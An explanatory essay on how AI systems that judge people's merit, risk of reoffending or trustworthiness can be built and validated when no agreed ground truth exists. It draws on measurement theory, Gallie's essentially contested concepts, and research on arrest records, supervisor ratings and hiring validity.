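# AI systems that judge people when there is no agreed ground truth

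## What it means for an AI system to judge a person

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to judge people. Employers use it to sort job applications, courts consult it about which defendants are likely to offend again, and anyone can ask a chatbot whether to trust a business partner or a babysitter. The output may be a score, a ranking or a few sentences of advice. Developers build and test such a system by comparing its outputs with answers they treat as correct, called the ground truth. Ground truth is easy to establish for images of handwritten digits, because people rarely disagree about whether a mark is a 3 or an 8. Developers have no such agreed answers for merit, dangerousness or honesty, so it is unclear what they mean when they call a system accurate.

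A recruiter might give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a job description and two résumés, and ask which applicant is better. The model's answer is a judgment of merit, and rejected applicants have challenged automated judgments of this kind in court. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this task in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They had to construct the résumés themselves, partly because real hiring data don't definitively record which applicant was better.

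Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to assess a defendant's risk when deciding whether to release them. People have long disputed whether the tool is racially fair. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how it combines criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency into a score from one to ten.

Questions about character are vaguer. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) described a babysitter to five language models and asked how many hours a parent should leave the children with her. They also tested four other scenarios, including a loan to a business owner and a donation to someone founding a charity. Across 43,200 runs in total, they varied how competent, kind and principled the person seemed.

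### The basic terms, on one case

A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another offence if released. This is the construct, meaning what the judgment is meant to be about. Nobody can look it up, so a developer picks a recorded outcome, called the criterion, to stand for it. The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years. Each past defendant then gets a label, which is the value of the criterion in that case, 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none.

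Suppose a court released 100 defendants and police arrested 30 of them again within two years. The base rate, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, is 30%. A model gives each defendant a score, which in this example is an estimated chance of arrest. It gives 60 defendants a score of 10% and the other 40 a score of 60%. If police arrested 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, the model is calibrated, because the outcome occurs about as often as the scores imply. A model that gave all 100 defendants a score of 30% would also be calibrated, but it would not help a judge tell which defendants are more likely to be arrested.

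To turn the score into a decision, the court needs a threshold above which it detains people. With a threshold of 50%, it would have detained 40 people, 16 of whom would not have been arrested if released, and released 60, 6 of whom would have been arrested. With a threshold of 5%, it would have detained everyone to prevent 30 arrests. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to jail a person who would have done nothing, compared with the harm of a new offence, which no amount of arrest data can settle.

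The choice of criterion matters as much as the choice of threshold. The U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) found that 71% of released prisoners had been arrested again within five years, while 46% had returned to prison. Part of the gap may come from coverage, since the arrest figure covers 34 states and the prison figure only 21, according to the Bureau's *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*. Return to prison also includes returns for parole or probation violations, so it is not simply a stricter measure of the same thing. A score calibrated to one of these criteria would badly misstate the other, yet either could be called "the risk of reoffending".

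For the two applicants, the criterion might be a supervisor's rating a year after hiring, and the decision might be whether to invite them to interview. It is hard to name a criterion for the babysitter, because most sitters never do anything that would enter a record, and the parent wanted to know about more than that.

### Three ways in which ground truth fails

Sometimes a fact exists but nobody observed it. A released defendant who commits an undetected burglary has reoffended, even if no record shows it. The gap is wider in hiring, because the employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that data on past decisions contain only the outcome of the action taken, not of the alternative. Researchers call the resulting labels selective because they cover only the people whom an earlier decision let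 through.

In other cases a record exists but is wrong. Police arrest some innocent people, and supervisors rate some employees on likeability. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show why the kind of error matters. If someone measures a person many times with an accurate ruler, the errors cancel out and the average approaches the true height. On dating sites, however, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. Collecting more profiles makes the average more precise but doesn't correct for the exaggeration. Arrest records and performance reviews can also contain systematic errors that favour or disadvantage particular groups.

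A recording convention can do similar damage. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compiler classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That was a sensible precaution for people who might eat them, but researchers who use the data today can no longer tell which mushrooms had been unknown. Recording an employee as "honest" because no complaints were received would hide uncertainty in the same way.

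The remaining failure is a dispute about the concept itself. One manager thinks the better applicant is the stronger programmer, another thinks it is the one who makes colleagues more productive, and a third gives weight to how far each has come from where they started. All three may still disagree after seeing a complete and accurate record of both applicants' careers. A rough test for this kind of failure is whether the disagreement would remain even with perfect records. If it would not, the problem is in observation or recording.

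A single label often has several of these failures. An arrest record omits unsolved burglaries and includes mistaken arrests, and people also disagree about whether possessing a small amount of cannabis shows the kind of danger that a bail decision is about. The amount of disagreement does not reveal its cause. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites a set of about five thousand comparisons in which human experts judged the answers of language models and agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreement in the other 20% could come from carelessness or from questions that had no right answer. Logic can show how many mistakes the experts must have made if an answer key exists, but it cannot establish whether one exists.

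### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes that persist even with perfect information are more than clashes of taste. Two people who disagree over whether a picture is painted in oils share an understanding of "oils", so they can settle the matter by inspecting it. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may share no such understanding, yet each can offer evidence and reasons, and neither is just confused. Gallie held that the proper use of certain concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes".

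His illustration is an invented championship. Teams play a game something like skittles, each in its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. There are no points, judges or closing date. The team that plays best is the champion, and every team's supporters claim the title for their own side. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and even rival supporters can acknowledge it as the "effective" champion without conceding that it plays best.

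Gallie gave five conditions for a concept of this sort. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as achieving it must be open to unpredictable change as circumstances change. People who use the concept must know that others use it differently, and must defend their own use against theirs. He added two conditions to justify continuing the dispute. All sides must trace the concept back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve on the original achievement.

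Gallie's main examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. In the dispute over social justice, one side takes it to mean that people receive what they merit, and the other that everyone who cooperates gets the means of a decent life. He also discussed verdicts on individuals. In one example, a speaker calls a man a good husband. Another grants that the man was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, but still objects, even though the two speakers agree on every fact either has mentioned. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) extends the analysis to "competence" and "professionalism" in medical education, where examiners have to apply these words to particular people.

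To appraise someone is to assert that they meet a standard. Calling a man wise also suggests how he will behave, but in Gallie's view that prediction is not what justifies calling him wise. If Gallie is right, a system could predict a person's conduct perfectly without settling whether the person is wise, trustworthy, or deserving.

Ernest Gellner and John Gray objected that nobody can tell an essentially contested concept from a muddled one. Perhaps "merit" is one word for several qualities, and people would stop arguing if they gave each its own name. Gallie anticipated this objection and answered it by appealing to a common exemplar. The teams in his example are playing the same game because each developed its style from the same admired model. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, makes this idea central to the theory. He argues that the Christian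 left and the Christian right in America could not settle their differences by adopting two new labels, since each claims to be the true heir of the same tradition.

The reply works less well for hiring than for religions, because it is hard to say what original exemplar of merit two recruiters share. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, attributes the many conflicting readings of Gallie partly to the obscurity of his own statement. But the objection changes little for the design of AI systems. Even if Gellner is right and the employer replaces "merit" with separate scores for skill, teamwork and progress, there is still only one job to fill, so someone has to decide how much each score counts. People who disagreed about merit would then disagree about the weights.

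Even when a concept is contested, some answers are better than others. Castleman and colleagues built their test on this fact. In each pair of unequal résumés, one applicant had every relevant qualification the other had and more, so any sensible weighting would favor that applicant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, since superseded, picked the stronger résumé in 96% of these pairs. Real applicants usually each have something the other lacks, so the choice between them depends on how their qualifications are weighted.

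### Why this is an alignment problem

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. For language models, much of this effort is training on human judgments. People rate or compare sample answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A user might describe a brother-in-law and ask whether he can be trusted with a loan. The model could answer yes or no, suggest things to check, or decline to judge. Any training on such questions will favour some of these replies over others, and the reply that developers train towards is called the target.

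If six raters in ten prefer one reply, a developer can reward that reply, reward each reply in proportion to its support, or leave such questions out of the training and accept whatever the model has learned from other text. Each option is a choice about what the model should aim for. The majority reply is like Gallie's effective champions in that everyone can see it has the most supporters, but this gives the minority no reason to think it is right.

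The choice also includes who the raters are and what they are asked. Högberg and colleagues note that the researchers who aligned a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, relied on 40 contractors and warned that they did not represent everyone the model would affect. In the experiments in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), some people reported whether a picture or comment had certain features, while others judged whether it broke a rule against those features. The first group's answers implied more violations, and models trained on those answers found violations more often than human judges did.

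Better models might remove only part of the difficulty. A stronger model could infer facts that nobody recorded, notice that a set of records is skewed, or even produce an argument good enough to bring people to agree. But training and testing both measure how closely a model's answers match the labels, and greater capability mainly improves that match, so even a flawless predictor of arrests predicts only arrests. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a test score at best measures performance on a particular data set and prediction problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which someone has to defend. Högberg and colleagues likewise deny that more or richer data could remove the choices behind a ground truth. They cite a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the investigators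 merged the types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%. The accuracy figures don't show which classification was right, because that depends on what the people planning a landing need to distinguish.

Consistent judgments do not make up for the lack of a ground truth. Lerman and Dover found that language models' judgments followed competence, kindness and integrity far more regularly than human participants' judgments did, but the models differed from one another. In the loan and donation scenarios, some counted kindness strongly in a person's favour, while others gave it little weight or even counted it against the person once competence and integrity were held equal. The experiment could not show which model was right, because there is no record of the correct amount to lend. A developer could train a model to set out the rival views and let the user weigh them. That approach is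 defensible, but it is also a choice about how the model should behave, and a user who wanted a yes or a no may rate the response poorly.

### Five standards of correctness

Choosing a target requires some rule for what makes a judgment right. Research on prediction, fairness and human labelling supplies five:

- A judgment is correct if it matches later outcomes, so that police do arrest about 30 in every 100 defendants whose score is 30%.
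- A judgment is correct if it matches the verdict that qualified human judges reach on the same evidence.
- Judgments are correct if they treat groups equally, for instance by making mistakes about men and women at the same rate.
- A judgment is correct if acting on it has good effects, for the person judged or for others.
- A judgment is correct if it follows from a legitimate procedure, one that people with the authority to do so have set up, that uses only permitted evidence and that the person judged can challenge.

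## Choosing a recorded outcome to stand for merit, risk or character

To check judgments against later outcomes, a developer needs outcomes that somebody recorded. Employers keep supervisors' ratings and police keep arrest records, but almost nobody keeps records of honesty. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the mid-twentieth century, when they had to work out what evidence would justify saying that a test measures a quality nobody can observe.

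### Construct validity

When Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* appeared in 1955, psychologists usually checked a test by correlating its scores with a criterion. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measurements have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they have a perfect rising one. Sometimes the correlation is enough. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. The paper dealt with the harder case, in which a tester claims to measure a quality that no available criterion fully defines. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports such a claim.

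In their example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a sceptic can answer that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. Scores should be related to students' career aims if the test measures ambition, and to friends' ratings of how tense each student is if it measures anxiety. The psychologist defends the anxiety reading by checking many such expectations, because no single correlation is enough.

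The criterion may also be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist checking a test against psychiatrists' ratings. The test treats counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". One easy-going patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Dot-counting might be just as good a sign of rigidity as blotter-straightening, so the disagreement does not show that the test is wrong.

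People can come to trust a measure more than the criterion that first justified it. They took early thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, for instance in giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and now nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. People could in principle come to trust an AI system's merit scores over supervisors' ratings in the same way. But that would take similar regularities that everyone accepts as bearing on merit, and people who disagree about merit will not accept the same ones. Cronbach and Meehl described this problem in psychological testing. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince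 the first that it does not.

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for construct validity into seven kinds. One of their examples is a score for teacher effectiveness that many American school districts calculated from changes in pupils' test results:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible? One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? Test results leave out whatever a good teacher does that no test picks up.
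- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with other trusted measures? Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.
- Discriminant validity: do the scores track something they shouldn't, such as how poor the pupils are?
- Predictive validity: do the scores predict relevant facts that played no part in calculating them?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores bear out what people have good reason to believe about effective teachers?
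- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the scores? Some teachers began to teach to the test.

Convergent evidence is easy to misread. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools that predict arrests, but if arrests are a poor record of crime, all of these tools have the same flaw.

### Merit depends on a purpose

An employer who trains a model on supervisors' ratings has already taken a view about what merit is. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Merit and Justice* (2000) that rewarding merit is "essentially underdefined" until someone specifies the objectives it should serve. On this view, no test, however good, could measure an applicant's merit without those objectives. For Sen, people's merit derives from the merit of their actions, which nobody can judge without some idea of a good society. A society that wants to avoid severe inequality, for example,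 would have to consider whether the talents it rewards tend to widen or narrow the gap.

Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, tries to answer Sen by stating the objectives. He imagines an official assigning two students, one more skilled than the other, to two colleges, one better than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the more skilled student would graduate with a skill level of 100 from the better college and 90 from the weaker one, while the less skilled student would reach 80 and 50, respectively.

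| What the official wants | Who goes to the better college | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To reward past achievement | The stronger student | That student has the better record |
| To produce the most skilled graduate possible | The stronger student | 100 is the highest level anyone can reach |
| To do the best for the weaker student | The weaker student | 80 is better than 50 |
| To produce the most skill in total | The weaker student | 90 + 80 = 170, and 100 + 50 = 150 |

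The official in the last row sends the weaker student to the better college because that student gains 30 from attending it, while the stronger one gains 10. If the gains were reversed, this official would send the stronger student. Whether stronger students should go to better colleges is therefore partly an empirical question, and past grades alone cannot settle it.

These officials would label the same two students differently, and a model trained on one official's labels would look inaccurate to another. Durlauf shows that merit becomes definite once someone has chosen a purpose. Sen could accept that, since he objected to people who speak of merit without choosing one. Merit is easier to define in contests, which have published rules that hiring usually lacks. The world chess champion is whoever wins under the rules, and Durlauf thinks merit there only has to mean rewarding past performance.

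### Supervisors' ratings

Many employers take good job performance as the goal and use a supervisor's rating as the record of it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 samples to measure how closely supervisors agree about the same employees. The correlation between their ratings, which psychologists call interrater reliability, was .65 overall, .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for other jobs.

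Reliability limits how well any prediction can match a rating. If a supervisor's quirks are unrelated to whatever the predictor measures, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. To see where the square root comes from, suppose the variance of the ratings, a measure of how much they differ, is 100. Of this, 65 comes from differences in performance that any supervisor would notice, and 35 from the particular supervisor's moods and tastes. Two supervisors' ratings then correlate .65, because only the 65 is common to both. A perfect predictor of performance tracks all of the 65 and none of the 35. The square of its correlation with one supervisor's rating is the share of the variance it tracks, so the correlation is √0.65, or about .81. The ceiling on this correlation is about .75 for managerial jobs and .82 for the others.

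A score that truly correlates .50 with performance would therefore correlate only about .40 with one supervisor's ratings. If the employer averages two supervisors' ratings, reliability rises to about .79 and the ceiling on the correlation to .89. A hiring model that correlates .90 with a single supervisor's ratings has probably learned that supervisor's quirks.

Researchers also run the formula backwards to estimate how well a hiring test would predict performance if ratings were free of error. An observed correlation of .30 becomes .37 if the ratings have a reliability of .65, and .42 if they have a reliability of .52, the estimate researchers commonly used before. The same test can therefore look better or worse depending on the reliability assumed. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a reliability estimate specific to the job rather than one overall figure.

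The formula treats all disagreement between supervisors as error, which may be too harsh. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, split the variation in two samples of ratings into its sources. More than 49% came from differences related to the rater, and more than 27% from a general impression of the employee. The separate qualities supervisors were meant to rate, such as teamwork, accounted for 1% to 11%. But one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees them managing deliveries, and the employee may be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues found that reliability rises considerably if even a moderate part of the differences between raters reflects real differences of this kind. They couldn't measure how large that part is, because nobody had varied the settings in which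 supervisors saw people work.

The opposite mistake is to treat whatever supervisors agree on as performance. Suppose that only 45 of the 65 points of shared variance come from performance, and the other 20 come from likeability, which affects all supervisors' ratings in the same way. The ratings still correlate .65. A perfect predictor of performance would correlate only √0.45, or about .67, with one supervisor's rating, while a model that also learns who is likeable can reach .81. An employer comparing the two on accuracy would choose the model that favours likeable people. Averaging ratings from more supervisors would not remove this shared bias. The employer could detect it only with evidence from outside the ratings, such as records of output or errors.

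Some developers train on past hiring decisions instead of performance, so the label records whom the company chose. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites a recruiting system at Amazon that marked down applicants from women's colleges. A model can predict such labels accurately and still judge applicants poorly, so Coston designed a test for one kind of failure. The tester lists some outcomes that the model may reasonably predict, such as later grades or employment, and one that it should not, such as gender. The tester then calibrates the scores separately to each outcome and compares the errors. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one.

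When Coston applied this test to an admissions model, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference. A pass only makes one bad explanation of the scores less likely, and doesn't show that the model measures a student's promise.

### Arrest as a record of offending

For risk, the usual criterion is a new arrest, which misses some crimes and includes some mistaken arrests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that researchers often test risk tools against re-arrest or a new conviction, so the gaps in the records affect the test as well as the training. These gaps also change with place and time, for instance when a city spends more on policing.

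Suppose that 40% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods offend again, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The records will show new arrests for 20% and 10% of the people released. Information about where someone lives therefore improves the prediction of arrest, and a model that gives people scores of 20% and 10% according to their neighbourhood is perfectly calibrated to arrests. But a judge who reads the scores as the chance of a new offence will think people from the first neighbourhood are twice as dangerous, when both groups are equally likely to reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood.

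Some researchers have tried to limit the effect of police discretion by counting only arrests for violent crime, where police have less choice over whether to make an arrest than they do with drug or traffic offences. The racial make-up of violent offenders is also roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest records. But arrests for violent crime are rarer, so there is less data, and it isn't clear that even these records are sound.

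Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined violent crimes that police in 16 American states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, leaving about 9,000 murders, 103,000 rapes, 101,000 robberies and more than three million assaults. They then compared how often Black and white offenders were arrested for each type of crime. After adjusting for state, they found that police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. Police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

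Many critics of risk tools would expect the reverse. Fogliato and colleagues attribute most of the difference to geography, because police made fewer arrests per crime in places where a larger share of the offenders were Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that people with good reason to distrust the police cooperate with them less. When they used regression to isolate the effect of the offender's race, the size and direction of the effect depended on which crimes they included.

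No single correction would make arrests an accurate measure of offending. Drug arrests may overstate the offending of Black people relative to white people, while assault arrests may understate it. Arrest rates also vary by type of crime, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate the risk from some people, such as sex offenders. Their data include only crimes known to the police, so if unreported crimes almost never lead to arrest, the share of all crimes that lead to arrest is lower than their figures suggest.

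One response is to draw a narrower conclusion from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They borrow a four-step procedure from educational testing: state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For a tool trained on arrests, the narrowed conclusion is about the chance of a new arrest within two years. A sheriff could use that directly to plan for the number of people entering a jail. Using it for a bail decision still requires an argument that the chance of arrest indicates danger, and that argument may hold for one type of crime but not another.

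The best-known case of a badly chosen criterion comes from American healthcare. Some hospitals and insurers used models to pick which patients with complex health problems most needed extra help. Many of these models used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of them. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care. Only 18% of the patients the model picked were Black, and Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same predicted costs. The model predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do, but cost was a poor measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem because they had separate information about patients' health. Researchers have much less separate information to check arrest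 records against.

### Does character show in behaviour?

Officials who try to record dishonesty tend to record something else. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which a claim form does not show, so the department used inaccurate claims as the criterion. Coston notes that this gave honest mistakes and lies the same label. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors were unevenly distributed by age and disability.

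Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have a stable trait of honesty to record. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that personality questionnaires seldom correlated above about .30 with what people did, and that behaviour in one situation poorly predicted behaviour in another. Small features of a situation could greatly affect behaviour. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

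The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1999) concluded from such findings that character traits, as people ordinarily think of them, may not exist. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted only narrow traits. A person might reliably show courage when sailing in rough weather with friends without being courageous in general. This position became known as situationism. If it is right, a model that rates a babysitter as "trustworthy" without naming a situation is describing a trait that doesn't exist.

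William Fleeson (2001) replied with evidence about averages. He asked people to report how they were behaving, several times a day for two or three weeks. The same person could be talkative or silent, careful or careless, at different times of the day. But a person's average over some of the reports closely matched their average over the rest, and these averages differed from person to person.

The arithmetic is the same as for supervisors' ratings, with occasions in place of raters. Suppose people's honesty on one occasion correlates .20 with their honesty on another. The average of 50 occasions would then correlate about .93 with the average of 50 more, but even a perfectly measured average would correlate only about .45 with a single act. Mischel and Fleeson can therefore both be right, because traits predict how people usually behave much better than they predict what someone will do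 next.

Fleeson's reply helps with some questions about the babysitter but not others. A parent who wants to know whether she is generally patient is asking about an average, and reports from many evenings could answer that. But dozens of quiet evenings hardly test whether she would stay calm if a child were choking, because that concerns one act in a rare situation. Averages can also mislead about honesty. Someone who handles money correctly 99 times and steals on the hundredth has an excellent average, but many people would not call that person honest. A developer who uses average behaviour as the criterion for character has replaced the ordinary idea of character with a different one.

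### Personality from a photograph

Most employers can find a photograph of an applicant, even if they have few other observations. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used photographs to estimate the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,909 MBA graduates of leading American business schools. Their algorithm came from another research team, which had trained it on volunteers' photographs and answers to a personality questionnaire. They then examined whether the scores were related to the graduates' careers.

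Guenzel and colleagues found that men whose photographs scored in the top fifth for "desirable" personality earned 8.4% more in their first job after an MBA than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the difference was 11.8%. Adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph reduced these differences to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The Black–white pay gap in the same data was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The scores were only weakly related to grades and test results, so an employer who already had those would still learn something from the photograph. The vast majority of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

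The results look weaker as evidence about personality. The algorithm's scores had correlations of .14 to .36 with people's questionnaire answers, so they accounted for about 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers, which were themselves only self-reports. A "desirable" personality was whatever mix of traits went with higher pay in the sample, so the study gives no independent reason to call it desirable. A data company had also estimated the pay figures from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. They therefore cannot show whether one person earned more than another with the same history in the same post.

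Cronbach and Meehl would ask what else could explain the result, and one possibility is that employers may simply prefer certain faces. The scores would then predict pay even if they contained no information about personality. Adjusting for attractiveness and race only partly rules this out. Guenzel and colleagues found that photographs taken about eight years apart gave similar scores, but this shows that the algorithm is consistent, and it could give a face the same wrong score twice. In a later version of the study, Guenzel and colleagues (2026) report that people earn more when their photo-based traits suit the demands of their occupation. This is somewhat better evidence because a general preference for certain faces would not easily produce that pattern, although employers in different fields could prefer different faces.

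Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology", after the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and noted that critics had debunked earlier attempts to infer sexuality or criminality from faces. The comparison is fairer as a criticism of inferring what someone is like from the correlations with career outcomes than as a criticism of the correlations themselves, which it doesn't refute.

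Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate screening applicants by photographs of their faces. They think developers could program such a system to give equal results across racial groups. The harder problem, in their view, is that an employer could still reject one white man in favour of another because of the shape of his face. If the rejected man had worked for years to become more conscientious, his photograph might not show it.

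## How well scores predict outcomes, and what missing outcomes hide

Once an employer or a court has chosen a criterion, however imperfect, it can find out who predicts it best. Even if two recruiters never agree on what merit is, each can predict which new employees will still be in the job after a year, and the employer can check its records to see who was right more often. The same check works for a psychologist, a formula or a language model, and it gives no weight to seniority or confidence.

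### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical rules had predicted the same things, such as success in training or whether a parolee would offend again. The experts were clearly more accurate in at most one. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared the two across 136 studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the two performed similarly in the rest.

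Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of combining information about job applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings. Combining it with a formula produced scores that correlated .44 with later job performance, compared with .28 for experts' overall impressions, which often drew on additional information. One reason for the difference is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while an expert weighs them differently from one applicant to the next.

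Meehl also gave the best-known argument for experts. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he usually does. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl accepted this but doubted that experts could tell real exceptions from imagined ones often enough to predict better than the formula overall. A judge might likewise notice something about a defendant that no database contains, but this improves the judge's decisions only if the judge uses the information well.

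People come closer to matching algorithms at predicting reoffending than Meehl's studies suggest. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that people recruited online, with no legal training, predicted it about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but in three other data sets algorithms beat people. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such immediate feedback either. Algorithms also did better when there was more information about each defendant.

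### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists have studied prediction in hiring more thoroughly than in almost any other setting. They usually express a method's predictive validity as its correlation with later job performance. For over two decades, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It reported equal validity for cognitive ability tests and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains a set of revised estimates, most of which are lower.

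| Method | Validity in 1998 | Revised validity | Validity falls below this in one setting in ten | Top-half scorers who perform above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Life-history questionnaires, scored by what predicted performance before | .35 | .38 | .26 | 62% |
| Samples of the work itself | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
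| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the revised validities under a bivariate normal model. In this model, scores and performance each follow a bell curve, and performance rises with the score along a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

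performance = r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else

where r is the validity, and "everything else" has no relation to the score. On a chart with the score along one axis and everything else along the other, applicants form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. Those who score above the median fill half of the cloud. Those who perform above the median also fill half, turned from the first half by the angle whose cosine is r. For structured interviews this angle is about 65°, so the halves overlap for 115° out of 180°, or 64%. With angles in radians, the general formula is

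share of top-half scorers who perform above the median = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The same formula gives the chance that, of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score would perform better. An employer who used structured interviews to choose between them would choose correctly about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a method with no validity, such as tossing a coin.

Selective employers do better than this, because very high scores are more informative than scores just above the middle. If an employer hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, about 79% of those hired would perform above the applicants' median when the scores come from structured interviews, and about 71% when they come from ability tests.

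The revised validities are corrected for disagreement between supervisors. If supervisor ratings have a reliability of .60, as Sackett's group assumed, structured interview scores would correlate only about .33 with one supervisor's actual rating.

The estimate for ability tests has fallen again since the revision. The older figures came from studies at least 50 years old, so Griebe and colleagues (2022) pooled 113 studies from this century and found a correlation of .23, which would lower the 60% in the table to 57%. They suggest the correlation is lower because there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and because employers count teamwork, which depends less on cognitive ability, as part of performance.

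A method's validity also varies between settings, so an employer may not get the average. Structured interviews have validities from .18 to .66 in the middle 80% of settings, which correspond to 56% and 73% on the scale above. Some of that variation probably comes from how carefully employers design the interviews, and some from differences in the jobs or in what supervisors count as performance. Sackett and colleagues note that a cautious employer might prefer a life-history questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average validity but a better worst case.

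### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the fall since 1998 comes from one statistical adjustment, the correction for range restriction. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. If it hires high scorers, their scores will vary less than those of all applicants, and this restricted range makes the score look less useful than it was. Suppose a test correlates .50 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires everyone who scores in the top half. Among the people hired, the correlation will be only about .33.

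Researchers can reverse the calculation if they know U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores:

corrected correlation = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In the example, U is 1.66, which turns the .33 back into .50. Most studies do not report U, so reviewers usually averaged it over the studies that did and applied that average to every study.

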